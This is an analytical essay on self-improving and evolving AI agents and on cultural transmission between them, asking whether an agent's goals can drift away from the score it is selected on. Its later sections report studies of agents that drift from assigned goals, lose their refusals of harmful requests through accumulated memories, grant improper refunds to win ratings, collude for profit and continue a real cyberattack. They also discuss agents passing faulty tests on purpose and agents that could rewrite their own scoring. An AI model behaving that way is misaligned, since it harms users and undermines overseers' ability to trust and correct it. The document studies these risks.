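Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved the software around a language model and left the model's weights alone. This software includes the instructions that the model receives, its tools for editing files and the order in which it does things. Each new agent inherits its parent's code with a change:

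1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many working children already makes it less likely.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
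5. The new agent joins the archive, unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

In a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, the best of 80 new agents solved 50% of the problems it attempted, compared with 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks. Two agents were in progress at any time, so each took about eight hours from proposal to final score.

While an agent works on a task, it learns by reading files and running tests, and it forgets all this when the task ends. But the records of its attempts are kept, and the agent uses them to decide how its child should differ from it. The mutations therefore come from the inner loop, whereas in biology they are random with respect to anything the parent has learned.

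The agent's instructions are to solve the coding tasks, and its score is the share it solves, so the two loops have nearly the same aim. The system also relies on the assumption that an agent good at coding will be good at improving its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The model's weights and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

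Over 100 rounds, these agents learned to predict which research papers a conference had accepted and to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Their median score on papers they had not seen rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of this gain came from learning to use the right format. The evolved improvements included a persistent memory, which carries information from one round to the next.

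The robot task adds a third loop, because the robot learns to move from a reward function that the agent writes. In the final test, the robot had to raise its body as high as possible. A function that simply rewarded height scored 0.348, while the evolved agents' functions had a median score of 0.372. Robots trained on these evolved functions usually jumped instead of just standing tall. Like Batali and Grundy's simulated animals, which did better with somewhat distorted judgements, these robots came slightly closer to the outer goal by learning from a different goal.

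*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is, much as Goodman and colleagues looked beyond people's number of children in Uppsala. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem, so a change that takes a generation in the Darwin Gödel Machine happens within a single task. Editing code can therefore belong to either the inner or the outer loop.

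### Evolving the weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) evolved the weights of complete language models. In each round, their program makes 30 variants of a model by adding a small random number to each weight. It scores the variants on a task, and moves the original weights towards the variants that scored above average and away from the rest.

Suppose there are only two variants, and one weight is slightly higher in the first and slightly lower in the second. If the first variant scores 0.6 and the second 0.4, both results lead the program to increase that weight. The program does this for billions of weights at once, using the same few scores for all of them.

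Every variant in a round contributes to one new set of weights and is then discarded. All the variants in the next round descend from that set, whereas in natural selection some individuals leave descendants and others leave none.

The task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. After 500 rounds, a model with three billion weights had improved from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result on the same model. The inner loop in this system is very short, because a variant can reason in writing before it answers but carries nothing over to the next question.

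In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found a way to generate and test the variants with fewer computing resources, which allowed a population of 1,048,576 for a small model. They also trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems, letting it write up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30%.

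### How many inner steps?

The papers use different units, so the table shows how long one agent acts before the outer loop's next step, in whatever unit is available.

| System | Inner step | Inner steps per outer step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², slot machines | One pull | 10 to 500 | Changed weights |
| RL², small random worlds | One action | 100 to 1,000 | Changed weights |
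| LaMer | One attempt at a task | Up to 3 | Changed weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | One coding task | 10, 60 or 200 | Score and records |
| Hyperagents, paper review | One paper judged | 10 or 100 | Score and records |
| Qiu and colleagues | One arithmetic problem | Up to 200 | Score |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 14-billion-weight model | One token of reasoning | Up to 5,000 per problem | Score |

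The rows are not directly comparable, because a coding task is a much bigger step than a pull on a slot machine. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens for each coding task, 200 tasks would come to four million tokens, still only about 1/300 of the 1.2 billion updates that Pope attributes to a human brain in one generation.

In most of these systems, agents also don't carry over what they learned from one task to the next. An agent that learns in many short periods, starting afresh each time, has much less room to move away from its starting behaviour than one that learns continuously for the same total time.

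### Are large ratios inefficient?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope predicted that developers would avoid very large ratios of inner-loop to outer-loop computation because they waste computing power. He doubted that the ratio would ever reach even a few orders of magnitude. His main example was Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation, or even the whole inner loop, and got about the same performance.

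Evidence from some newer systems supports him. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives most agents only a short test because long ones are expensive. Sarkar and colleagues' largest population used about 180 times as many hours of computing as ordinary training of a comparable model, for an only slightly better result. But evolution is not always wasteful. When they used it to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, the model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for reinforcement learning on the same hardware in the same time.

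Pope's example is weaker evidence about agents that learn in context. The inner loop of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning adjusted a network's weights for each new task, but the outer loop could do nearly all of this work in advance. LaMer's outer loop cannot supply the locations of the mines on a new board. The agent has to find them out on its first attempt, and if it could not use that information on its second, it would lose much of the benefit of trying again. This learning also takes little compute, because the agent does it by writing and reading text.

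His argument also concerns how developers allocate computing power during training. Once a model is deployed, people pay for its inner work. Someone who asks for a difficult proof wants the model to reason for as long as the proof requires, and updating its weights more often would not be a substitute. If the agent also has a persistent memory, what it learns on Monday can affect what it does on Friday without any change to its weights.

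OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, gives an idea of the possible scale. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours. That is about 100 agent-years. Even at one token a second each, the agents would have written about 3.2 billion tokens, more than Pope's count of brain updates in a human generation.

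However, no single agent had close to a human lifetime of learning. At one token a second, each would have written about 317,000 tokens in 88 hours. The larger total is a good measure of the inner loop only to the extent that agents built on one another's results.

The number of agents and hours also doesn't show whether any weights changed during the run. If none did, the outer loop took no steps, and all 100 agent-years were spent in the inner loop. If OpenAI had updated the weights every hour, the agents would have done a little over one agent-year of work between updates. In either case, the run shows that a very large inner loop can be worth paying for. It doesn't show that the loop's aim changed, and the agents did produce a proof that passed a computer check.

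Pope suggested looking for accidental inner optimisers by searching for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer loop does. This search would miss an agent that learns in context, because such learning does not update parameters. Premise 4 therefore seems true of the agents now in use, although the ratios of inner to outer speed in published evolutionary experiments are still modest.

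### How gradient training differs from selection

Developers train most models by gradient descent. Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France is" and assigns "Paris" a probability of 10%. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, then adjusts the weights to raise it. It makes the same calculation for each word in an enormous amount of text. The human equivalent would be a small change to a woman's genes every time she did something that reduced her expected number of descendants.

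Selection uses much less information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes billions of decisions and receives one bit of information about all of them. The number of tasks an agent solves out of 60 has only 61 possible values, so it carries at most about six bits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection uses only such scores, while the agents that write the mutations can read the full records.

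The same essay gives a reason to keep the slow loop anyway. Bankruptcy and death are crude signals, but they measure the outcome that matters, whereas a fast learner may be getting better at the wrong thing.

A system with a population and a score does not necessarily resemble natural selection. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the method Qiu and colleagues used approximates a gradient by making random changes to the weights. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of scores, the resulting update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. The comparison with humans depends more on how long an agent acts between corrections and how much of its behaviour each correction takes into account.

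Frequent and direct correction also brings behaviour closer to the score, including any mistakes in it. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and rewarded it only for their length. With reinforcement learning, which uses gradients, the model sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols unless it was penalised for moving too far from the original model. Models trained by evolution did not do this, even without the penalty.

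Qiu and colleagues' suggested explanation is that their method rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a trick that depends on precise weights does badly in most of it. The experiment was small, with two training questions and four runs of each setting. It is also not an example of fitness divergence, because the model with the meaningless symbols had a high score, but the score did not measure what the researchers wanted.

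Gradient training can correct an agent only while training continues, so an agent that works for three days with fixed weights receives no such correction in that time. But unlike a newborn child, a trained model starts each task with what it has already learned, including a good deal about what people want. Its developers can also read its notes and stop it while it works.

### Learning quickly and wanting something new

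Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in a maze. The best strategy was to explore on the first visit, then go straight to the target on later ones. An agent that does this behaves very differently from one visit to the next, but its goal stays the same. This kind of adaptation doesn't create a gap between behaviour and fitness, however fast the agent learns.

We could tell this apart from a new objective by changing what earns the reward and making sure the agent knows. Suppose a coding agent has learned that its programs score well when they pass a set of tests. Its users then explain that the tests are faulty and that only working programs will now count. If the agent starts checking whether its programs work, it had only learned to pass the tests as a useful method. If it understands the explanation and still writes programs to pass the faulty tests, passing them has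 become an objective in its own right.

Ackley and Littman's agents judged their situation by a standard that never changed during their lives, so they could not acquire a new objective. Language-model agents have no such separate standard. Their goals and their information about the world both arrive as text, so a note in an agent's memory can change either. A note that says "the tests are in this folder" adds information, but one that says "always make the tests pass" could become a goal if the agent reads it at the start of every later task.

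An agent that evolves its own code could also pass a changed goal to its descendants, because the code contains the model's instructions. Selection would favour the change if it raised the score, whatever else it did. Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that if a benchmark omits qualities such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the problem over successive generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

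Because the scoring in these experiments is fixed, divergence can at least be detected. In preliminary work with hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues also explored automatically improving the rule for choosing parents. If agents could rewrite the scoring as well, they could make whatever they were pursuing count as fitness, and the measured shortfall would disappear even if their behaviour had not improved.

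## Cultural transmission between artificial agents

Artificial agents could keep more of what they learn if they passed it to other agents and later agents built on it, as in human culture. The comparison with humans holds only if what agents learn can also spread for reasons other than the score that decides which agents get copied. Among people, for example, small families spread even though they left fewer descendants. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, points out that cumulative culture needs accurate transmission as well as lasting records.

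### Cultural generations with frozen weights

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that small neural networks can accumulate knowledge without changing their weights. They trained networks with RL² and gave each one a companion to observe. During training, the companion was a program that had access to the solution but made deliberate mistakes. The researchers then froze the weights, set new problems, and replaced the companion with earlier copies of the network.

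Each cultural generation had four steps:

1. A small group of agents starts on the same problem, with identical weights and blank memories. Each works separately.
2. On the first trial, an agent can always observe the previous generation. This becomes less likely with each trial. With four trials, the chances at any moment are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%.
3. On the last trial, each agent therefore acts alone.
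4. The program picks the agent that earned the most reward on its last trial. The next generation observes that agent repeating its performance.

In one task, agents guessed the digits of a hidden sequence, and a trial ended at the first mistake. Later generations outperformed earlier ones, a single agent with the same total experience, and the flawed companions used in training. In a second task, agents had to visit goals in the right order on a small grid and could see only the nine squares in front of them. Accumulating knowledge over generations again worked better than learning over a single long lifetime, but performance dropped slightly on the last trial or two, when agents rarely or never had another agent to follow.

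The third task was to find a short route through six cities without full information about their locations. Routes became shorter over the generations. The comparison is weaker here because networks trained for one long lifetime made no real progress, so Cook and colleagues could compare only with networks trained for shorter lifetimes.

Agents accumulated less if their training companions had been too accurate, probably because the agents came to rely on copying and explored too little. If the companions had been too random, the agents did not learn to use what they observed.

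Many of these cultural generations can pass without the outer loop changing the weights. In the digit task, an agent's life lasts at most four trials of 24 guesses, or 96 guesses. Training the weights took 8 million steps, about as many as in 80,000 such lives. The weights then stayed fixed, so the experimenters could have run any number of cultural generations.

However, Cook and colleagues selected culture for fitness, since they used reward to choose the best agent. The human equivalent would be a rule that children may copy only the adults with the most descendants. In the digit task, agents could observe the whole previous generation, but the program sorted that generation by performance, and training had rewarded agents for making good use of what they saw. The experiment shows that fast culture can raise the assigned score, but its design gave habits that lower the score little chance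 to spread.

### Evolving agents that share experience

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent learns only from its own parent's records. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents pool their records, and each parent's successor learns from the whole pool. For each parent, the pool contains the changes it has made to its own code, its attempt at a task it failed, a log of the tools it used and the result.

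They choose parents by a combination of performance and novelty:

parent score = success rate × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. An agent's selection score is the fraction of tasks it solves multiplied by the square root of its novelty. A hypothetical agent that solves 60% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Another that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it is chosen ahead of the better performer.

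With sharing, the best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the best agent from a version without sharing that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the best agent scored 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without it. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had accumulated improvements from 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best agent without sharing. Some of the isolated lineages discovered useful tools that never reached their version's best agent.

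*The View from Nowhere* (2026) extends the idea by using results from the whole evolving population to decide how each parent should change. This raised scores on both benchmarks and used fewer tokens in total. *OpenKAGE* (2026) notes that Weng and colleagues' agents pool their records without consolidating them. Its own agents build up a shared store of knowledge and skills, which the researchers also transferred to a new group. This is closer to human culture because the knowledge can outlast the whole group that produced it.

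Weng and colleagues' agents share experience only when they produce successors, so there is one exchange for each step of selection. Their culture therefore has a speed ratio of 1, counted in exchanges, and has no time to diverge from the score before selection acts again.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly selection can steer inherited text at this speed. Twenty copies of a language model, differing only in their standing instructions, answered arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory and no information about how they were paid.

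When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When they were instead charged one unit for every token they wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents with short answers survived and short answers were usually wrong. The assigned score still improved. Each agent received 100 units a round, so the average net loss fell from 209 units to 60 as average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. In a control with random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance.

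Selection for relative earnings can also favour agents that make everyone poorer, like the gene that shrinks its own species' population. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to benefit others. The top-earning half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among copies of GPT-4o.

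### Conventions that nobody chose

Language models can also influence one another without any selection of agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each game, each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a memory of only its last five games and no information that it belonged to a larger group.

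Most of the populations agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. Two agents choosing at random match 10% of the time, so their average result is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points. After agreement it is +100. This culture spread between contemporaries and greatly raised the assigned score, but it did not accumulate, because later agents could not improve on a letter.

Every letter offered the same reward, but agents settled on some far more often than others. In games with only two letters, Q and M, copies of one model had no measurable preference at first but chose M 56% of the time by their third game. The bias came from how they reacted to failure, so testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed it. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

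A population can therefore move consistently in a direction that the score does not favour. This was harmless here, but the same bias might have kept the population on M even if M had scored slightly lower than Q. Ashery and colleagues did not test this. They did add agents that always played the letter the population had not settled on. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

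### What survives retelling

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by Perez, Kovač and colleagues, a model received a human-written text and passed its own version to another copy of itself, and so on for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The experiment had no score and no selection among agents, so any consistent change came from the retelling.

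Rude and abusive language almost vanished, whatever the starting text. Other features, such as length and reading difficulty, moved towards values that depended on the model. To measure this pull, the researchers fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on an attractor, *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures the strength of the pull. Suppose texts are scored from −1 to 1 for how positive they sound, with *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4. The attractor is then 0.5, and a text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100.

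The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The result after one step often did not reliably predict the result at the end of the chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less abusive than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less abusive than Mistral-7B's.

These attractors act like the inherited biases that influence what people copy. They depend on the model's fixed weights, so training can steer culture even without further selection. Perez and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened the pull away from abusive language. But the chains passed on text without accumulating useful knowledge, and the text was not scored, so the results do not show whether such a pull raises or lowers fitness.

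Cook's, Ashery's and Perez's experiments did not test current models. Cook's used small specialised networks, and Ashery's and Perez's used language models that are now several generations old. More recent work has examined agents that can write files, search for information and decide whether to share it.

### Copying whatever is in view

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a complete record of agents that left notes on a public wiki. Each agent was active for only an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, but the pages remained. The record includes what each agent could have read before it wrote.

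The agents mostly copied whatever was visible. If a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, a newcomer chose it about a fifth of the time. The number of agents that had already used the page mattered much less. Newcomers also built their usernames from pieces of recent names. How often each piece appeared matched a simple model in which agents copied 93% of pieces at random from the last thirty names and invented the rest.

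Agents copied one another here for reasons other than fitness. A username had no obvious effect on how well an agent did its task, and nothing suggests that the names improved. The notes may have been useful, but De Marzo and colleagues analysed where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded things. Copying of this kind has no preferred direction, so it resembles changes in fashion more than the long decline in human family size. It does give a lot of influence to whichever agent writes first.

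Agents may copy indiscriminately even when results are available. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), participants searched a map and could see their neighbours' positions. Language-model agents moved close to a neighbour's last position 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. Agents that copied more earned only slightly more (correlation 0.25).

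### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion. People could tell their agents what to post, so what looked like culture spreading between agents may have come from people. A security breach revealed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

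Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous activity from human influence. The agents' software normally activates them at regular intervals of four hours or more, while people can intervene at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the result is 0.25. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

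Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six widely reported themes began with a clearly autonomous account. The percentages are less certain than this conclusion, because one long gap between posts can make a regular agent look irregular. For example, nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length of a shutdown during the study, give a coefficient of variation of 1.5. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also warns that public activity alone cannot show how much of it humans prompted.

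*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little evidence that agents learned from one another. An agent's next posts moved no closer to its own posts with the most votes than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. No agents remained influential for long, and the site developed no shared memory, so there is little sign that culture accumulated.

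*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports instead that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities. The two results could both be true if agents copy the style of whichever page they are on, as on the wiki, and carry little of it elsewhere. They would then conform within each community without changing much overall. Neither result shows whether this culture raised or lowered fitness, because Moltbook assigned its agents no common task score and votes did not determine which agents were copied.

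### What newer models gain from one another

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 recent models on a task with a clear score. Each group had five copies of one model, and each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing only a few inputs per function. In the main comparison, all five copies had the same functions. Some groups had a message board, but nobody told the agents to use it or described the other agents to them.

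Google's Argon 4 improved most. Its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero scores 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. Most other models gained little, and several posted nothing. In one run that the researchers examined closely, Argon agents asked one another to hold back their tests until they had a joint plan, while Astra agents shared results after using most of their tests.

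Some models also shared more when sharing was worthwhile. Sol agents with 16 tests per function posted about the same amount before reading a colleague's message whether or not their functions overlapped. After reading one, they posted 31.8 more messages per run if all the functions were shared, but only 7.7 if none were. In these runs, agents copied data and methods from their contemporaries, and the best agents raised their scores by doing so. But each run started afresh, so nothing accumulated from one group to the next.

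Cultural accumulation may depend on how well agents check what they copy. In Zhuang (2025), *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, groups of small models gained 8.8 to 18.9 points on mathematics tests by learning from one another, and peer checking was the main reason the improvements lasted. Mathematics is a favourable case because agents can often check a solution, whereas advice is harder to check when its effects appear only much later.

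In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let agents write instructions for solving tasks, called skill files, and copy and revise one another's files. Each agent earned reward only for its own tasks and used one token budget for both learning and acting. With access to peers, one model reached good skills sooner and another used a third fewer tokens for learning. But neither clearly outperformed agents that worked alone with the same number of learning tokens.

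Copying often made sense for the individual agent. In a simpler test with 25 simulated slot machines, a GPT-OSS-20B agent chose from its peers a machine better than any it had found on its own in 93% of comparable cases where it copied. But groups that copied tried fewer machines, much as the copiers in Rogers' model relied on others to check the environment. A simple statistical rule with the same access to peers did benefit from that access, so useful information was available.

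The agents' weights stayed fixed, but the agents copied skill files from one another and built on what they copied, so the files met two of the conditions for culture. By the end, most agents' skills traced back to one or two of the group's first revisions. If one of those revisions had included a bad habit that did not affect the rewards, most of the group could have ended up with it.

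## Would a gap open within one artificial generation?

The outer loop makes no corrections between selection steps. If agents exchange notes for thirty days before a program decides which of them to copy, a bad habit that appears on the second day can spread for the remaining twenty-eight. But the agents' scores won't necessarily fall, because earlier selection may have prepared them for what they learn in that time, or their learning may be aimed at higher scores.

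Suppose that every generation starts with blank memories, does the same kinds of task and develops much the same habits. By day ten, most agents skip a slow check that prevents serious errors. Agents whose weights make them less inclined to skip it score higher, so the program copies them, and the habit becomes rarer. Selection has acted on the results of the same learning many times, however much the agents learn in a month. But if their notes survive, generation 50 starts with everything that the 49 earlier generations wrote, and selection has never acted on agents that had read all of it.

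The moving-target model can illustrate the difference. Suppose culture moves behaviour *k* = 0.1 away from the fittest value in each generation, and selection then closes a fraction *s* of the distance. If each generation starts afresh and repeats the same movement, inherited changes gradually cancel it. If each generation instead continues from where the last one stopped, culture adds another 0.1 every time, and the distance approaches *L* = *k*/*s*.

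| Generation | Culture repeats, *s* = 0.5 | Culture accumulates, *s* = 0.5 | Culture repeats, *s* = 0.02 | Culture accumulates, *s* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.092 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.037 | 3.2 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The gap in the first generation is *k*, however strong selection is. That is 2% of the final gap when *s* is 0.02, and half of it when *s* is 0.5. Strong selection therefore makes the final gap much smaller, and most of that gap appears almost at once.

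An *s* of 0.5 is more realistic for software than for animals. In this model *s* cannot exceed heritability, which is often well below one half in animals, whereas a program can copy an agent exactly. Strong selection also makes the first gap more harmful, because fitness then falls more steeply on either side of the best value. With a genetic variance of 0.4, the first gap lowers fitness by 0.6% when *s* is 0.5 and by about 0.03% when *s* is 0.02. The final gap lowers it by 2.5% when *s* is 0.5 and by 46% when *s* is 0.02.

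The model assumes that culture moves behaviour away from what scores well. Testing this in real agents would require measuring fitness divergence in a loop that selects among them. The closest experiments so far have instead measured things such as whether agents keep to their instructions or refuse harmful requests.

### Goals that drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal. The drift score was the drop in the share of money that went into suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

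They tested four models, with 20 random variations of each setting. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few emphatic sentences about ignoring everything else almost eliminated the drift.

Agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In another test, they pursued profit for a while to raise money, then had to return to their main goal of reducing emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the worse they did at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already had.

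Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the drift disappeared when a meaningless message of the same length replaced the profit-seeking phase. Drift increased with the number of gibberish replies the agents gave in that phase. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

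If the explanation is right, a long inner loop contributes to drift because it gives the agent more of its own behaviour to imitate. But if the agent had spent those quarters reducing emissions, the same tendency to imitate itself would keep it pursuing its goal.

Newer models drift less from their goals when they work alone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with emails and news articles, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for 30 quarters. The study then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal in all the takeover tests. Several other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept stocks that they should have sold.

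One agent's record therefore changed what its successor did, without any change in weights. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered completely. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, so the agents that kept seeking profit may have missed it, and their behavior doesn't establish that they had acquired profit as an objective of their own. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

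### Agents that stop refusing

An agent's own notes can also weaken the effect of its safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its input, although its weights were the same.

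They also followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The timing depended on a single event, so the agent's speed of learning would not have predicted it. Granting refunds would raise an agent's fitness if its owner selected agents by customer ratings, and probably lower it if the owner selected them by profit.

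Harmless experience can have a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories only from ordinary tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests. On one web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a further test, memories raised GPT-4o's rate to 51%, but extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%, so longer input alone did not explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues concluded that agents learned from the memories to act. A record of completed tasks contains many examples of proceeding and few of declining, so it consistently pushes agents towards acting even though each entry is harmless.

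One of Shao's experiments did include selection. A program spent 20 rounds searching for better ways to organise a model's work on coding problems, and the researchers kept the version that performed best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning version wrote three answers and chose among them, and it tended to choose a more detailed answer even when that answer was more harmful. The search selected for coding performance, not refusals, so this is a case of unscored behaviour getting worse, which is a different problem from fitness divergence.

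The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. This assumes that selection does not act on safety. If selection closed a tenth of the shortfall in each generation, the total loss would level off at about 9%.

### A fall in the agents' own reward

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to fitness divergence. Agents could answer mathematics problems by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or by using a tool, which was more accurate but had a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents built up experience on easy problems, then faced hard ones.

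One small model had been trained to use the tool when needed. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. Its average net reward on a hard problem, calculated from these figures, fell from about 2.47 points to 1.97. Its weights had not changed, so the same agent could have earned a quarter more without the experience of those five rounds.

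This is a shortfall in what the agent was rewarded for, but only on hard problems. On easy ones, skipping the tool saved half a point and hardly affected accuracy, so the habit might raise the agent's overall reward if most problems were easy. Accuracy also rose and fell between rounds. The experiment had no outer loop, because nobody copied agents according to their rewards, but it does show how learning in one set of conditions can lower an agent's reward in another.

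Han and colleagues also tested imitation, in a game for eight agents. In each round, agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Everyone else's money stayed the same. All the agents saw the results before choosing again.

Collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough for it to succeed, but declined when it took six or eight, often almost to zero by the third round. The agents exchanged information equally often in both cases, so the difference came from whether collusion paid. Their training had discouraged collusion, but successful colluders earned more, so the spread of collusion would have raised fitness in any loop that selected agents by their earnings.

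Agents have also followed one another into harmful behaviour outside such games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team can behave differently from a single agent even if no agent learns anything from one task to the next. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It followed up on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues).

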